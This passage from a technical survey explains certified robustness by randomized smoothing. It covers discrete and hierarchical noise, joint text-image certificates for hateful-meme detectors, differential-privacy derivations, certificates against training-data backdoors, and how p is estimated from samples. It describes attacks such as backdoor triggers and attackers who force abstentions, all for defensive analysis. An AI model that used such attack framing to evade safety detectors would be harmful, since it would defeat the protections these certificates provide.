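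The mass of each class comes from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials whose success probabilities may differ. Here a success is a position at which the copy differs from x. For copies of x, r_a trials have success probability f₊ and r_d trials have success probability f₋. A copy of x' differs from x wherever the noise keeps the attacker's value, so the probabilities are 1 − f₋ for the additions and 1 − f₊ for the deletions.

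We can compute the masses by adding one changed position at a time. If the new position flips with probability f, then

new mass(q) = (1 − f) × mass(q) + f × mass(q − 1)

Take f₊ = 0.1 and f₋ = 0.6, and let the attacker make two changes to an abstract.

| Attack | Masses under x for q = 0, 1, 2 | Masses under x' | Least p for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deletions | 0.16, 0.48, 0.36 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.778 |
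| One deletion, one addition | 0.36, 0.58, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.58, 0.36 | 0.800 |
| Two additions | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | 0.863 |

In the middle row, the class q = 1 contains copies in which the deleted word's entry flipped (mass 0.54) and copies in which the added word's entry flipped (mass 0.04). Both kinds have ratio 1, so they belong to the same class even though the first is over 13 times as likely as the second.

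A label with p = 0.82 keeps its majority if the attacker deletes two words or swaps one for another, but may lose it if the attacker adds two. To certify a plain L0 budget of two, we have to check every way of splitting it between additions and deletions, and use the highest p that any of them requires, 0.863. A budget of r takes r + 1 checks, each with only r + 1 classes.

The method extends to data with more than two values, such as images with a mostly black background. The noise then changes zeros at one rate and non-zero values at another. The attacker's budget has three parts because the attacker can also change one non-zero value into another.

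Links and words can have their own rates and budgets too. Bojchevski and colleagues form a class for every pair of flip counts, one for the links and one for the words. They multiply the two masses together to get the class's mass, and the two ratios together to get its ratio. With two additions and three deletions allowed in each part, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 classes. The program has to sort them because a single flip count no longer determines their order. Each further part with its own budget multiplies the number of classes again.

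#### Noise that only deletes

Setting f₊ = 0 gives noise that never adds anything. x and x' can then both produce a copy only if it has zeros at all the changed positions. This shared class has mass f₋^r_d under x and f₋^r_a under x'. Filling the classes gives

p' = p × f₋^r_a, if the attacker only adds

p' = 1 − (1 − p)/f₋^r_d, if the attacker only deletes (and 0 if this is negative)

With f₋ = 0.8, a label with p = 0.99 is certified against 17 deletions but only three additions. No value of p can certify four additions, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, which is below 0.5. Deletions are easier to certify because the noise can turn x into any noisy copy of an input with words deleted, but not into a copy that still contains an added word.

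A certificate for deletions is useful even though attackers usually find it easier to add links to a network than to remove them, because the network being classified may already contain links that an attacker added. The original network is then a few deletions away, and the certificate guarantees that it would get the same label.

### Adding noise to randomly chosen parts

In a network of 2,810 papers, an attacker who controls one paper may rewrite its whole abstract but can't change the others. Adding noise to every abstract damages many papers to protect against changes to one. Masking whole abstracts protects against any rewrite but removes everything the classifier could have learned from them.

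Scholten and colleagues combine the two approaches in hierarchical smoothing. They represent the input as a table in which each row is one part, such as a paper with its words or a pixel with its three colour values. The method selects each row independently with probability w and adds noise only to the selected rows. The attacker may change at most r rows, and a second budget limits the changes within them.

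The method also appends a column to the table showing which rows the noise selected. If a copy marks a changed row as unselected, that row is unchanged from the input, so the copy can come from x or from x' but not from both. Both inputs can produce the copies in which the noise selected all r changed rows, which happens with probability w^r. The worst classifier therefore returns the label on every copy that only x can produce, which adds Δ = 1 − w^r to p and nothing to p'.

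The remaining p − Δ has to come from the shared copies. Within this group, the problem is the familiar one for the noise on the changed rows alone, so its worst-case curve applies. Call this curve L. Within the group, the label has probability (p − Δ)/w^r, and so

p' = w^r × L( (p − Δ)/w^r )

when p is at least Δ, and zero otherwise. Any noise that treats entries independently and has a known certificate can supply L. If w = 1, the formula reduces to L(p). If the noise masks every selected row, L(u) = u and the formula becomes p − Δ, the bound for independent masking.

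For example, let w = 0.9, with f₊ = 0.1 and f₋ = 0.6 for selected abstracts as before. Suppose p is 0.95 and the attacker adds two words to one abstract. Then Δ is 0.1, and the label has probability 0.85/0.9, or about 0.944, on the shared copies. The curve for two additions lowers this to about 0.719, and multiplying by 0.9 gives p' = 0.65. If the attacker instead adds one word to each of two abstracts, Δ rises to 0.19 and p' falls to 0.57. Spreading the same changes over more abstracts helps the attacker because the noise is less likely to select every altered abstract.

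Since p' can never exceed w^r, this factor also limits the budget. Scholten and colleagues found that w = 0.81 worked well for the citation network and w = 0.85 for small colour photographs. At these settings, a majority certificate can cover at most three papers or four pixels, however reliable the base classifier is.

The rows can also have different selection probabilities, provided the attacker cannot influence those probabilities. The worst attack then changes the r rows that the noise is least likely to select, so w^r becomes the product of the r smallest probabilities. For example, if three rows have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 and the attacker can change two of them, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

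#### What the extra column costs

Without the column, if a row matches the clean one, the noise may have skipped it, or selected it and happened to change nothing. The row's probability under x is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases, so the entries on which x and x' agree no longer cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio then depends on the full contents of the rows, and each altered input needs its own calculation.

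The certificate also holds for a classifier that ignores the column, because it covers every classifier that receives the column. But the worst of these may use the column, so the bound can be lower than necessary for one that ignores it. In the one-word example, suppose each row is one word, w is 0.4, and the noise replaces a selected word with a uniform draw from the four-word vocabulary. "Slow" then stays the same with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and becomes each other word with probability 0.1. This is the uniform substitution from earlier, which guarantees p' = 0.65 at p = 0.95. With the column, the classifier's input shows which words are random draws, so the noise is no better than masking and the guarantee drops to 0.35.

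The loss is negligible for long rows because it comes from the chance that the noise turns an altered row into an exact copy of the clean one. For an abstract containing 50 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, with rates f₊ = 0.01 and f₋ = 0.6, this chance is below 10⁻³⁰.

### Words and an image together

A meme can be hateful even if its caption and picture are each harmless alone, so a safety detector has to judge them together. Delattre and colleagues derive a certificate for the case where an attacker can change both. The attacker may change a limited number of words and move the image by a distance of at most D. The smoothing adds discrete noise to the text and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.

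Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the product of the ratio for its text and the ratio for its image. The worst classifier returns the label when this product is above a cut-off t. Let c be the likelihood ratio of the noisy text, and let s again be how far the noisy image lies from the clean one in the direction of the attack. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

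s ≤ D/2 + (σ²/D)(ln c − ln t)

So the worst classifier still divides the images with a flat boundary, but the boundary's position depends on the noisy text. If that text is much more likely to have come from the clean input than from the altered one, the classifier returns the label even for images that lie far towards the altered image.

The cut-off t has to give the label its measured probability p. Adding up over all noisy texts z gives one equation with one unknown:

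Σ P(z) Φ( D/(2σ) + (σ/D)(ln c(z) − ln t) ) = p

As before, P(z) and P'(z) are the probabilities of z under the clean and the altered input. The left side falls steadily as t rises, so a program can find t by repeatedly halving an interval. Substituting it into

p' = Σ P'(z) Φ( D/(2σ) + (σ/D)(ln c(z) − ln t) − D/σ )

gives the bound. Texts with the same ratio share a term, so for r words changed under uniform substitution each sum has at most 2r + 1 terms. Fractional votes are unnecessary because the Gaussian noise breaks the ties: two copies with the same text ratio almost never have the same image ratio as well.

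Delattre and colleagues prove that the bound never rises as the image moves further, because a larger shift spreads the likelihood ratio more widely around the same mean. Using the full distance D therefore covers the whole budget. With uniform substitution, all texts with r changed words give the same result.

The theorem assumes that the clean text can produce every noisy text that the altered one can. Masking violates this assumption, but the argument for hierarchical smoothing still gives a bound. Both inputs can produce the same noisy text only if the mask hides all r changed words, so the bound is m^r × L((p − Δ)/m^r), where Δ is 1 − m^r and L is the Gaussian curve.

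#### Why separate certificates do not add up

Suppose the text is the word "slow", with the same four-word noise as before, and p = 0.95. Changing the word to "brisk" can lower p' to 0.65, and moving the image by σ can lower it to 0.74. Both values are above 0.5, so the label is certified against either change alone. If the attacker makes both changes, the equations give p' = 0.40, so the label can change.

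The classifier that attains this bound returns the label in these cases:

| Noisy text | Image may lie this far towards the altered one |
|---|---|
| "slow" | 3.99σ |
| "dull" or "tense" | 2.05σ |
| "brisk" | 0.10σ |

The predicted class can keep its majority under either attack alone but lose it when the two are combined, so separate certificates cannot rule out the joint attack.

Delattre and colleagues explain this by the shape of the region that the worst classifier accepts. Combining separate tests would accept a pair when its text passes one fixed cut-off and its image passes another, so the image cut-off would be the same for every accepted text. In the table, it varies with the text. Their proof uses a text with two possible noisy versions, whose likelihood ratios are printed as 1 and a large number M. This is impossible, because two distributions over two outcomes can't agree on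 one and differ on the other. The argument works with ratios of 1/M and M, which are possible.

Applying the certificates one after the other gives a valid bound. In the example, the word change leaves a probability of at least 0.65, and applying the Gaussian curve to 0.65 leaves at least 0.27. Applying the image certificate first gives 0.14. Both bounds are lower than the exact 0.40 because each step allows a different worst-case classifier, whereas a real attack is made on a single classifier.

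On memes that were harmful only when image and text were combined, the joint certificate reduced the average certified image distance slightly if the attacker could append words to the text but not change existing ones. The distance was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covered the image alone. When the attacker could change any token, the average text budget fell from 1.02 for text-only smoothing to 0.33 for the joint certificate.

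## Reaching the same bounds through differential privacy

For the attack on a meme's words and picture, applying two certificates in turn gave a valid but weak bound. Differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing the people whose data they summarize, has better ways to combine several noisy steps. The first analysis of randomized smoothing also used differential privacy, before Cohen and colleagues found the tight bound for Gaussian noise.

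Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of its patients plus some random noise. Differential privacy requires that changing one patient's record barely affects the probabilities of what the hospital might publish. For certificates, we treat the sentence as the database, each word as one record and the noisy copy as the published result. The noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sentences x and x' that differ in one word and any event S,

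P(S) ≤ e^ε P'(S) + δ

Here P(S) and P'(S) are the probabilities that noisy copies of x and x', respectively, fall in S. For a budget of r words, the inequality must hold for every sentence x' within L0 distance r of x, which usually requires a larger ε or δ.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, made this connection for images, with pixels as the records. Since the inequality covers every event, it covers the event that the base classifier returns the label, so p ≤ e^ε p' + δ. It also covers the event that the classifier returns any other label. With x and x' exchanged, this gives 1 − p' ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ. Rearranging produces two lower bounds:

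p' ≥ (p − δ)/e^ε

p' ≥ 1 − δ − e^ε(1 − p)

Lecuyer and colleagues stress that the test has no failure probability, whatever the value of δ. A larger δ only lowers the bounds, so δ is not the probability that the certificate fails.

They also prove the first bound for classifiers that return scores between 0 and 1. The average score is the area under the curve of Pr(score > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities satisfies the inequality, so the average does too.

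### The condition of Lecuyer and colleagues

Let q be the highest probability of any competing label on the clean input. The attack can lower the winner to (p − δ)/e^ε and raise the competitor to e^ε q + δ. The winner stays ahead if the first value exceeds the second, which gives the condition

p > e^(2ε) q + (1 + e^ε) δ

In the one-word example (V = 4, a = 0.7, b = 0.1), no noisy copy is more than seven times as likely under one input as under the other. The noise is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 7 and δ = 0, and the condition becomes p > 49q. With two labels, q is 1 − p, so this condition requires p > 0.98, whereas p = 0.929 is enough under the greedy filling.

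The privacy guarantee alone is enough to give the 0.929 threshold. At p = 0.98, the condition uses a lower bound of 0.14 on the winner's probability and an upper bound of 0.14 on the competitor's. But with two labels the probabilities sum to 1, so the winner's must be at least 0.86. The second lower bound uses this fact, and it exceeds one half when 7(1 − p) is below 0.5, or when p is above 0.929.

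With many labels, comparing the winner with its competitors can again be the better test. If each competitor has probability at most 0.01, the condition requires only p > 0.49.

The original analysis by Lecuyer and colleagues gives a looser bound for Gaussian noise. It uses a standard formula under which noise of standard deviation σ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy against a shift of εσ/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), for ε up to 1. At p = 0.9 with two labels, the best choice of ε and δ certifies a distance of about 0.39σ, compared with the exact 1.28σ.

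### WordDP

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to text. Its method, WordDP, certifies robustness against an attacker who replaces up to r words with synonyms. WordDP adds noise by sampling from the sentences that up to r such replacements can produce, with higher probability for those that the base classifier scores similarly to the input.

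The method uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for making private choices from a discrete set. It gives each candidate z a utility u(z) = e^(−d(z)), where d(z) is the total absolute difference between the label scores for z and for the input. It then picks z with probability proportional to exp(ε u(z)/(2s)), where the sensitivity s is the largest amount by which changing the input can change a candidate's utility. The mechanism has δ = 0, so the condition for a certificate is p > e^(2ε) q.

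Exact sampling would require running the classifier on every candidate. Wang and colleagues instead draw candidates uniformly and weight their scores by exp(ε u(z)/(2s)). Omitting the normalizing constant scales every label's total by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the condition. Certifying an IMDB review took 6.25 seconds, compared with 230 seconds for Ye and colleagues' method.

WordDP certified almost nothing on IMDB once ε reached about 1.5. At that ε, the condition requires p above 0.953, while the second lower bound would require only p above 0.888.

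The proof also has a gap, because the exponential mechanism requires the same candidates for both inputs, and these can differ. Suppose the input is "slow film", the only synonyms are "sluggish" for "slow" and "movie" for "film", and r = 1. The candidates are "slow film", "sluggish film" and "slow movie". If the attacker submits "sluggish film", the candidates are "sluggish film", "slow film" and "sluggish movie". Only the clean input can produce "slow movie", so no finite ε satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. The candidates match if r is at least the number of replaceable words, since both inputs then allow every combination.

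The stated sensitivity is also too small. Wang and colleagues take d to be at most 1, which makes s about 0.63, but two lists of scores that each sum to 1 can differ by a total of 2, which makes s about 0.86. With the smaller value, the proof supports a guarantee of only 1.37ε.

Their own test gives a further reason for doubt. They attacked AG News inputs that WordDP had certified, and at the best setting WordDP classified 71.9% of the attacked versions correctly. Its accuracy without an attack was close to 100%, so many certified labels must have changed. The attack drew synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, so some replacements may have been outside the table that the certificate covers.

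### Masking and substitution as privacy guarantees

The ablation certificate relies on the fact that no event's probability can fall by more than Δ(r), the probability that some changed word is visible. This is a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = Δ(r) for sentences within L0 distance r. With these values, both lower bounds become the ablation bound, p' ≥ p − Δ(r), and the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues becomes p > q + 2Δ(r), the same lead over a runner-up that ablation requires.

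Allowing a larger ε does not reduce δ, because the event that at least one changed position shows its original word has probability Δ(r) under x and zero under x', and zero times e^ε is still zero. This guarantee would protect personal data poorly. With four of 20 words visible, δ is 0.2 for one changed word because a fifth of the copies show that word.

Uniform substitution is a form of randomized response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer a sensitive question at random, so no one can be sure that any single answer is true. If a ≥ b, a noisy word is at most a/b times as likely under one input as under the other, so changing one word gives ε = ln(a/b) and δ = 0. The ratios multiply across positions, so changing r words gives ε = r ln(a/b). *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) uses a version with three bits, each flipped with probability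 0.34. Changing one bit there gives ε = ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66.

The same noise satisfies other pairs of ε and δ too. In the one-word example, the total variation distance is 0.6, so the pair ε = 0 and δ = 0.6 also holds. The two pairs give three lines:

p' ≥ p/7, from ε = ln 7 and δ = 0

p' ≥ p − 0.6, from ε = 0 and δ = 0.6

p' ≥ 1 − 7(1 − p), from ε = ln 7 and δ = 0

These are the three pieces of the worst-case curve, and the highest of them at each p is the whole curve.

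With two changed words, the largest likelihood ratio is 49, so ε = ln 49 works with δ = 0. For ε = ln 7, the smallest δ that works is the largest possible value of P(S) − 7P'(S). Only the copy with ratio 49 adds to this difference, because no other copy has a ratio above 7. That copy has probability 0.49 under x and 0.01 under x', so δ = 0.49 − 7 × 0.01 = 0.42.

| ε | δ | Lower bounds on p' | Least p for a majority |
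|---|---|---|---|
| ln 49 | 0 | p/49 and 1 − 49(1 − p) | 0.9898 |
| ln 7 | 0.42 | (p − 0.42)/7 and 0.58 − 7(1 − p) | 0.9886 |
| 0 | 0.72 | p − 0.72 | impossible |

The middle row gives exactly 173/175, the same value as filling the classes. Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) gives a slightly stricter requirement. The five lines in the table make up the whole two-word curve.

#### Applying a one-word guarantee twice

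Another way to cover two changes is to apply the one-word curve to its own output. This is group privacy, which extends a guarantee for one record to several. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that no better rule exists when one knows only the guarantee for a single record.

For a particular kind of noise, though, a direct calculation can give a tighter bound. In the substitution example, applying the one-word curve twice requires p above 0.9898, while the direct calculation requires p above 0.9886. For ablation with four of 20 words visible, applying the curve twice allows for a loss of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, while the exact loss is 0.368. The two-step bounds are looser because, as with the meme, each step allows a different worst classifier.

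### Why the full set of pairs gives the exact bound

For fixed inputs x and x', the smallest δ that works with a given ε is

δ(ε) = Σ max(0, P(z) − e^ε P'(z))

The event S that maximizes P(S) − e^ε P'(S) contains the copies that contribute a positive amount, which are those with a likelihood ratio above e^ε. The sum of these contributions is also known as the hockey-stick divergence, and the function δ(ε) is the privacy profile of the pair. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) states the same fact in terms of tests, where the best test accepts exactly the outcomes whose ratio is above e^ε. The Neyman-Pearson lemma selects the same kind of set.

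We can now recover the greedy formula, in which H is the class where the running total reaches p. Choose ε so that e^ε equals that class's ratio c_H. Only the classes above H contribute to the profile, so

δ = (P_1 + … + P_{H−1}) − c_H (P'_1 + … + P'_{H−1})

Putting this into (p − δ)/e^ε gives

p' ≥ P'_1 + … + P'_{H−1} + (p − P_1 − … − P_{H−1})/c_H

This is the greedy solution, so for each p, one well-chosen pair gives the exact bound. The best pair changes with p, so a pair fixed in advance usually gives a loose bound at other values of p.

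If c_H is below 1, ε is negative. The usual definition of differential privacy excludes negative ε, but the inequality still holds. When x and x' have symmetrical roles, as in uniform substitution, a negative ε gives the same line as the second lower bound with the corresponding positive ε.

Ye and colleagues used the same inequality in their proof for synonym lists, without mentioning privacy. Their multiplier λ equals e^(−ε), so choosing the best λ means choosing the best pair (ε, δ).

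Each pair defines a line that touches the worst-case curve from below. A convex curve is the highest of these lines at every point, so the lines and the curve contain the same information (convex duality). Discrete noise needs only one line for each likelihood-ratio class, while the smooth Gaussian curve needs infinitely many.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) credits an earlier framework by Dvijotham and colleagues with showing that a certificate becomes tight when it uses every hockey-stick divergence, but says that using all of them is infeasible in practice. For uniform substitution it is easy, because r changed words require at most 2r + 1 values of ε.

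#### Trade-off functions

Dong and colleagues replace the pair of numbers with a whole function. For tests that try to tell x from x', their trade-off function f gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms. In smoothing, these two rates are p' and 1 − p, so

smallest p' = f(1 − p)

The trade-off function f is the worst-case curve with its horizontal axis reversed. For a single pair (ε, δ), Dong and colleagues give f as the higher of the two lower bounds derived above, or zero if both are negative. They show that a set of pairs corresponds to the maximum of the functions for the individual pairs, and that the full privacy profile determines f.

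The formula for Gaussian noise is f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − D/σ), and setting α = 1 − p gives the Gaussian worst-case curve. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use this to derive the tight radius of Cohen and colleagues from differential privacy. Their general test certifies a label when f(1 − p) is at least 1 − f(q), where q is the runner-up's probability. (The inequality should be strict, because equality allows a tie.)

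Dong and colleagues also quote a theorem by David Blackwell about when one pair of distributions is easier to tell apart than another. If the first pair's trade-off function is nowhere above the second's, some random procedure turns the first pair into the second. Chen and colleagues used the converse to show that uniform substitution has a higher trade-off function than masking, by turning masking into substitution.

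### Combining several noisy steps

A simple way to combine successive steps in differential privacy is to add their parameters, giving ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. The result can be looser than necessary. In the two-word example, adding the one-word pairs (ln 7, 0) and (0, 0.6) gives (ln 7, 0.6), while the exact δ for ε = ln 7 is 0.42. With δ = 0.6, neither lower bound can exceed one half, so the pair can't certify any prediction. Dong and colleagues point out that no single pair can describe the combined guarantee exactly.

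The exact calculation uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which adds across independent steps because the ratios multiply. In the one-word example, under x, the logarithm is ln 7 with probability 0.7, zero with probability 0.2 and −ln 7 with probability 0.1. The sum of two independent draws has five possible values, and their probabilities are the five class masses for two changed words. The earlier rule, which adds one changed position at a time, is therefore a method of combining privacy guarantees.

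Privacy researchers call the distribution of this logarithm the privacy-loss distribution, and they have programs, called accountants, that combine many of these distributions numerically. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) describes how accountants also yield trade-off functions. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to binary randomized response repeated with two different values of ε. The same calculation would cover a binary string in which some positions receive more noise than others.

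The composition rules of differential privacy are especially useful when a later step depends on the output of an earlier one. Lyu and colleagues built an image classifier with two such steps. The first uses a noisy copy of the image to decide which areas matter. The second masks the rest of the original image and adds fresh noise before classifying it. The composition theorem applies to both steps even though the mask depends on the noise in the first.

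Two Gaussian steps with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ give the same guarantee as one step with standard deviation σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². Two steps with σ = 1 thus give the same radius as one step with σ = 0.71, which is 0.91 when p = 0.9. Averaging two independent noisy copies of the input would give the same guarantee, so letting the second step adapt to the first doesn't weaken it. For attacks that may change every pixel slightly, Lyu and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing.

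#### Random subsets

Subsampling means running a noisy procedure on a random part of the data. It strengthens a guarantee because an altered record outside the sample cannot affect the result. Suppose the noise masks each word with probability one half and then applies the four-word substitution to the visible words. If x and x' differ in one word, the outputs in which that word is masked are equally likely under both, so they add nothing to δ(ε) when ε is at least zero. Masking therefore halves δ(ε) for every such ε.

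The pair (0, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.3), so p' is at least p − 0.3. The smallest p that guarantees a majority falls from 0.929 to 0.8, although the base classifier now sees fewer words and may reach a lower p. Masking at this rate without substitution could not certify any change. Dong and colleagues find subsampling easier to analyse with pairs, so they use pairs to prove their theorem and then convert the result into a trade-off function.

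### Attacks on the training data and the input together

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters training examples so that the model gives wrong outputs on inputs containing a certain trigger, then adds the trigger to a test input. A certificate against this attack must cover random noise in both training and prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the two stages as one noisy procedure. The procedure's input is the training set and the test input, and p is the probability that a newly trained model returns the label on a new noisy copy of the test input.

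The paper combines the privacy profiles of the two stages and then converts the result into a certificate. For a winner with probability p and a runner-up with probability q, the label cannot change if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − q − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest probability the winner can have after the attack, and one minus the second is the highest the runner-up can have. Bojchevski and colleagues make the same comparison by filling the classes in both directions. Both maxima include negative values of ε. The test certifies the earlier one-word case with p = 0.9 and q = 0.02. The condition of Lecuyer and colleagues with ε = ln 7 fails there because 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 is greater than 0.9.

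One application divides the training set into N parts, trains a model on each and picks one of the models at random. If R altered examples affect at most R parts, the chosen model is unaffected with probability at least 1 − R/N. Let δ_b(ε) be the profile of the noise added to the test input. The combined profile is

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) δ_b(ε)

This gives the same worst-case formula as hierarchical smoothing, with R/N in place of the probability that a changed row receives no noise. Suppose N = 100, R = 10 and the attacker also changes the word in the one-word example. At p = 0.95, the label's probability is still at least 0.9 × (7 × 0.85/0.9 − 6) = 0.55. Without the attack on the training data, the bound would be 0.65.

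#### Splitting the attacker's options

An attacker who may add or remove R training examples can split these changes between additions and removals in R + 1 ways. The backdoor paper computes a profile for each split and takes the lowest of the resulting bounds. Merging the profiles before computing a bound can give a weaker certificate.

The synonym lists of different lengths show why. One substitute gave the bound p − 0.4 and another gave (p − 0.2)/2. Both equal 0.2 at p = 0.6, but a merged profile has to use the larger δ at each ε, and the best bound it gives there is (p − 0.4)/1.5, or 0.133. The merged bound is weaker because the lower of the two original curves is not convex, so straight lines that stay below it cannot reach it at the bend.

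Dong and colleagues proved the duality for symmetric relations, such as changing a word. Adding examples is a different attack from removing them, so the backdoor paper extends the proof to asymmetric relations. These need negative values of ε, because swapping x and x' no longer gives an attack of the same kind.

#### Noise during training

The paper also certifies models trained with DP-SGD, a differentially private version of stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a random batch of examples, limits how much any example can influence the update, and adds Gaussian noise. Deriving the distribution of the final model directly would be intractable, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Instead, subsampling theorems give a privacy guarantee for each step, and composition combines these into a guarantee for the whole training run.

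One experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. Each training step included each example with probability 0.00256, and the noise had a standard deviation three times the largest influence one example could have. The paper reports that in this range a step behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with its standard deviation divided by the sampling probability. With eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps, this approximation implies that a label with p = 0.9 remains the prediction when up to about 26 examples are added or removed.

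Here, p is a probability over both training runs and noisy inputs. Each independent sample used to estimate p requires training another model, although the same models can be reused for many test inputs.

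## From sampled votes to a certified number of changes

The formulas so far turn p into a guarantee, but there are usually too many noisy copies to compute p exactly. So one classifies a random sample of copies and replaces p with a lower bound that holds with high confidence.

The usual procedure comes from Cohen and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi adopted it unchanged for masking:

1. Draw a small selection batch of noisy copies and pick the label that the base classifier returns most often.
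2. Draw a fresh and larger certification batch of N copies, and count the K copies that get this label.
3. From K and N, compute a lower bound on p. The bound may exceed the true p with probability at most α, which one fixes in advance.
4. Compare the bound with the stored least p for r = 0, 1, 2, … and report the largest r whose requirement it exceeds. For r = 0 the requirement is one half. If the bound fails even that, abstain.

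A lower bound on p is enough because the worst-case curve never falls as p increases. Testing many values of r does not lower the confidence level, because all of these comparisons are correct whenever that single bound is correct.

For a 20-word sentence with four words visible, certifying one change requires p above 0.7, and certifying two requires p above 0.8684. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label, the observed share of 0.9 is above the threshold for two changes, but the lower bound on p at α = 0.001 is about 0.867, so the certificate covers only one. With 9,000 of 10,000 copies, the share is the same, but the lower bound rises to about 0.890 and the certificate covers two changes.

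Using a separate batch to select the label prevents bias. Suppose two labels each have probability one half. If the same batch were used to pick the label and bound its probability, the label tested would be whichever got more votes by chance, and the probability of a false result would double. With a fresh batch, the label is fixed before the count begins. A poor choice in step 1 does little harm, because a label without a true majority will almost always fail in step 4. A detector needs no selection batch because it always tests the label "harmful".

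### The Clopper–Pearson bound

In 1934, C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the lower bound used in step 3. The bound is the value of p at which K or more votes out of N would occur with probability α. If K is zero, it is zero.

Suppose 9 of 10 copies get the label and α is 0.05. The probability of at least nine votes is 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = p⁹(10 − 9p), which equals 0.05 when p = 0.606, so the lower bound on p is 0.606. If the true p were 0.6, the bound would be too high only when at least nine copies got the label, which happens with probability 0.046. The same reasoning works for any true p, so the bound fails with probability at most α.

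For large N, a program can compute the bound with a standard library function instead of summing binomial terms. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies a system for recognizing images by their fingerprints, gives the bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1.

In the example, the bound fails with probability 0.046, although α allows 0.05. The difference arises because vote counts are whole numbers. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) removes this difference with a randomized version of the interval and proves that the result is optimal.

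The same paper addresses the need to choose N before seeing any votes, a problem that wastes more computation. Checking the bound after every thousand copies and stopping once it passes is not valid, because each check adds another chance of passing by luck. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, so a program can stop as soon as it has enough copies to decide.

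The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to yes-or-no votes. For a detector that returns scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound by subtracting √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) from the average score. With a million copies and α = 0.01, this is about 0.0015, whereas Clopper–Pearson subtracts only 0.0000046 from a unanimous vote of the same size. The difference matters a great deal for the detectors discussed below.

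### What the confidence covers

The confidence level 1 − α applies to one input. Before the noise is drawn, the procedure has at most an α chance of issuing a false certificate for that input. For a test set of 10,000 inputs at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten. Cohen and colleagues call the certified accuracy they report "approximate" for this reason. They also derive a correction that makes the figure hold for the whole test set, and find that its effect is negligible when α is small.

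Chen and colleagues certify 50 harmful prompts at 99% confidence each and say that they do not correct for the number of prompts. The noise is independent across prompts, so the chance that all 50 bounds hold is only guaranteed to be at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Using α = 0.0002 for each prompt would give 99% confidence for the whole set. With a million copies, this would lower the bound from a unanimous vote only slightly, from 0.9999954 to 0.9999915.

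The averaged guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues takes much less computation. Their certificate needs one run of the model per image, plus 50 to pick the label, whereas the ordinary procedure in their comparison uses 2,000. But with an averaged guarantee, the overall error rate can be low while one class of inputs gets many false approvals. The ordinary certificate rules this out because its α holds for every input separately.

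### Abstaining

A certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses the exact probabilities. A deployed system has to estimate the vote on each input, which takes far fewer copies than certification does. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues compares the two most frequent labels and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced so uneven a split. With 100 copies, two labels and α = 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67 votes to be returned.

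On ImageNet photographs, this procedure abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000.

An attacker can make abstention much more common without breaking any certificate. In the 20-word example, a label with p = 0.9 may drop to p' = 0.532 after two changes. The certificate is still correct because the label keeps its majority. But if the remaining votes all go to one other label, a system that draws 1,000 copies needs about 553 votes to answer, so it will abstain about nine times in ten. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin over the competing labels, not only that the label wins. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own classifier, they counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

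### Staying above one half or beating the runner-up

With more than two labels, there is a choice of rules for step 4. For masking, where an attack moves any label's probability by at most Δ(r), Levine and Feizi state both. The majority rule asks that the label stay above one half:

lower bound on p − Δ(r) > 1/2

The runner-up rule asks that it stay ahead of every competitor:

lower bound on p − Δ(r) > highest upper bound on a competitor + Δ(r)

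The runner-up rule relies on several estimates, and Levine and Feizi require their bounds to hold for all labels at once, with a total failure probability of α. The simplest way to ensure this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of labels and computes each bound at that stricter level.

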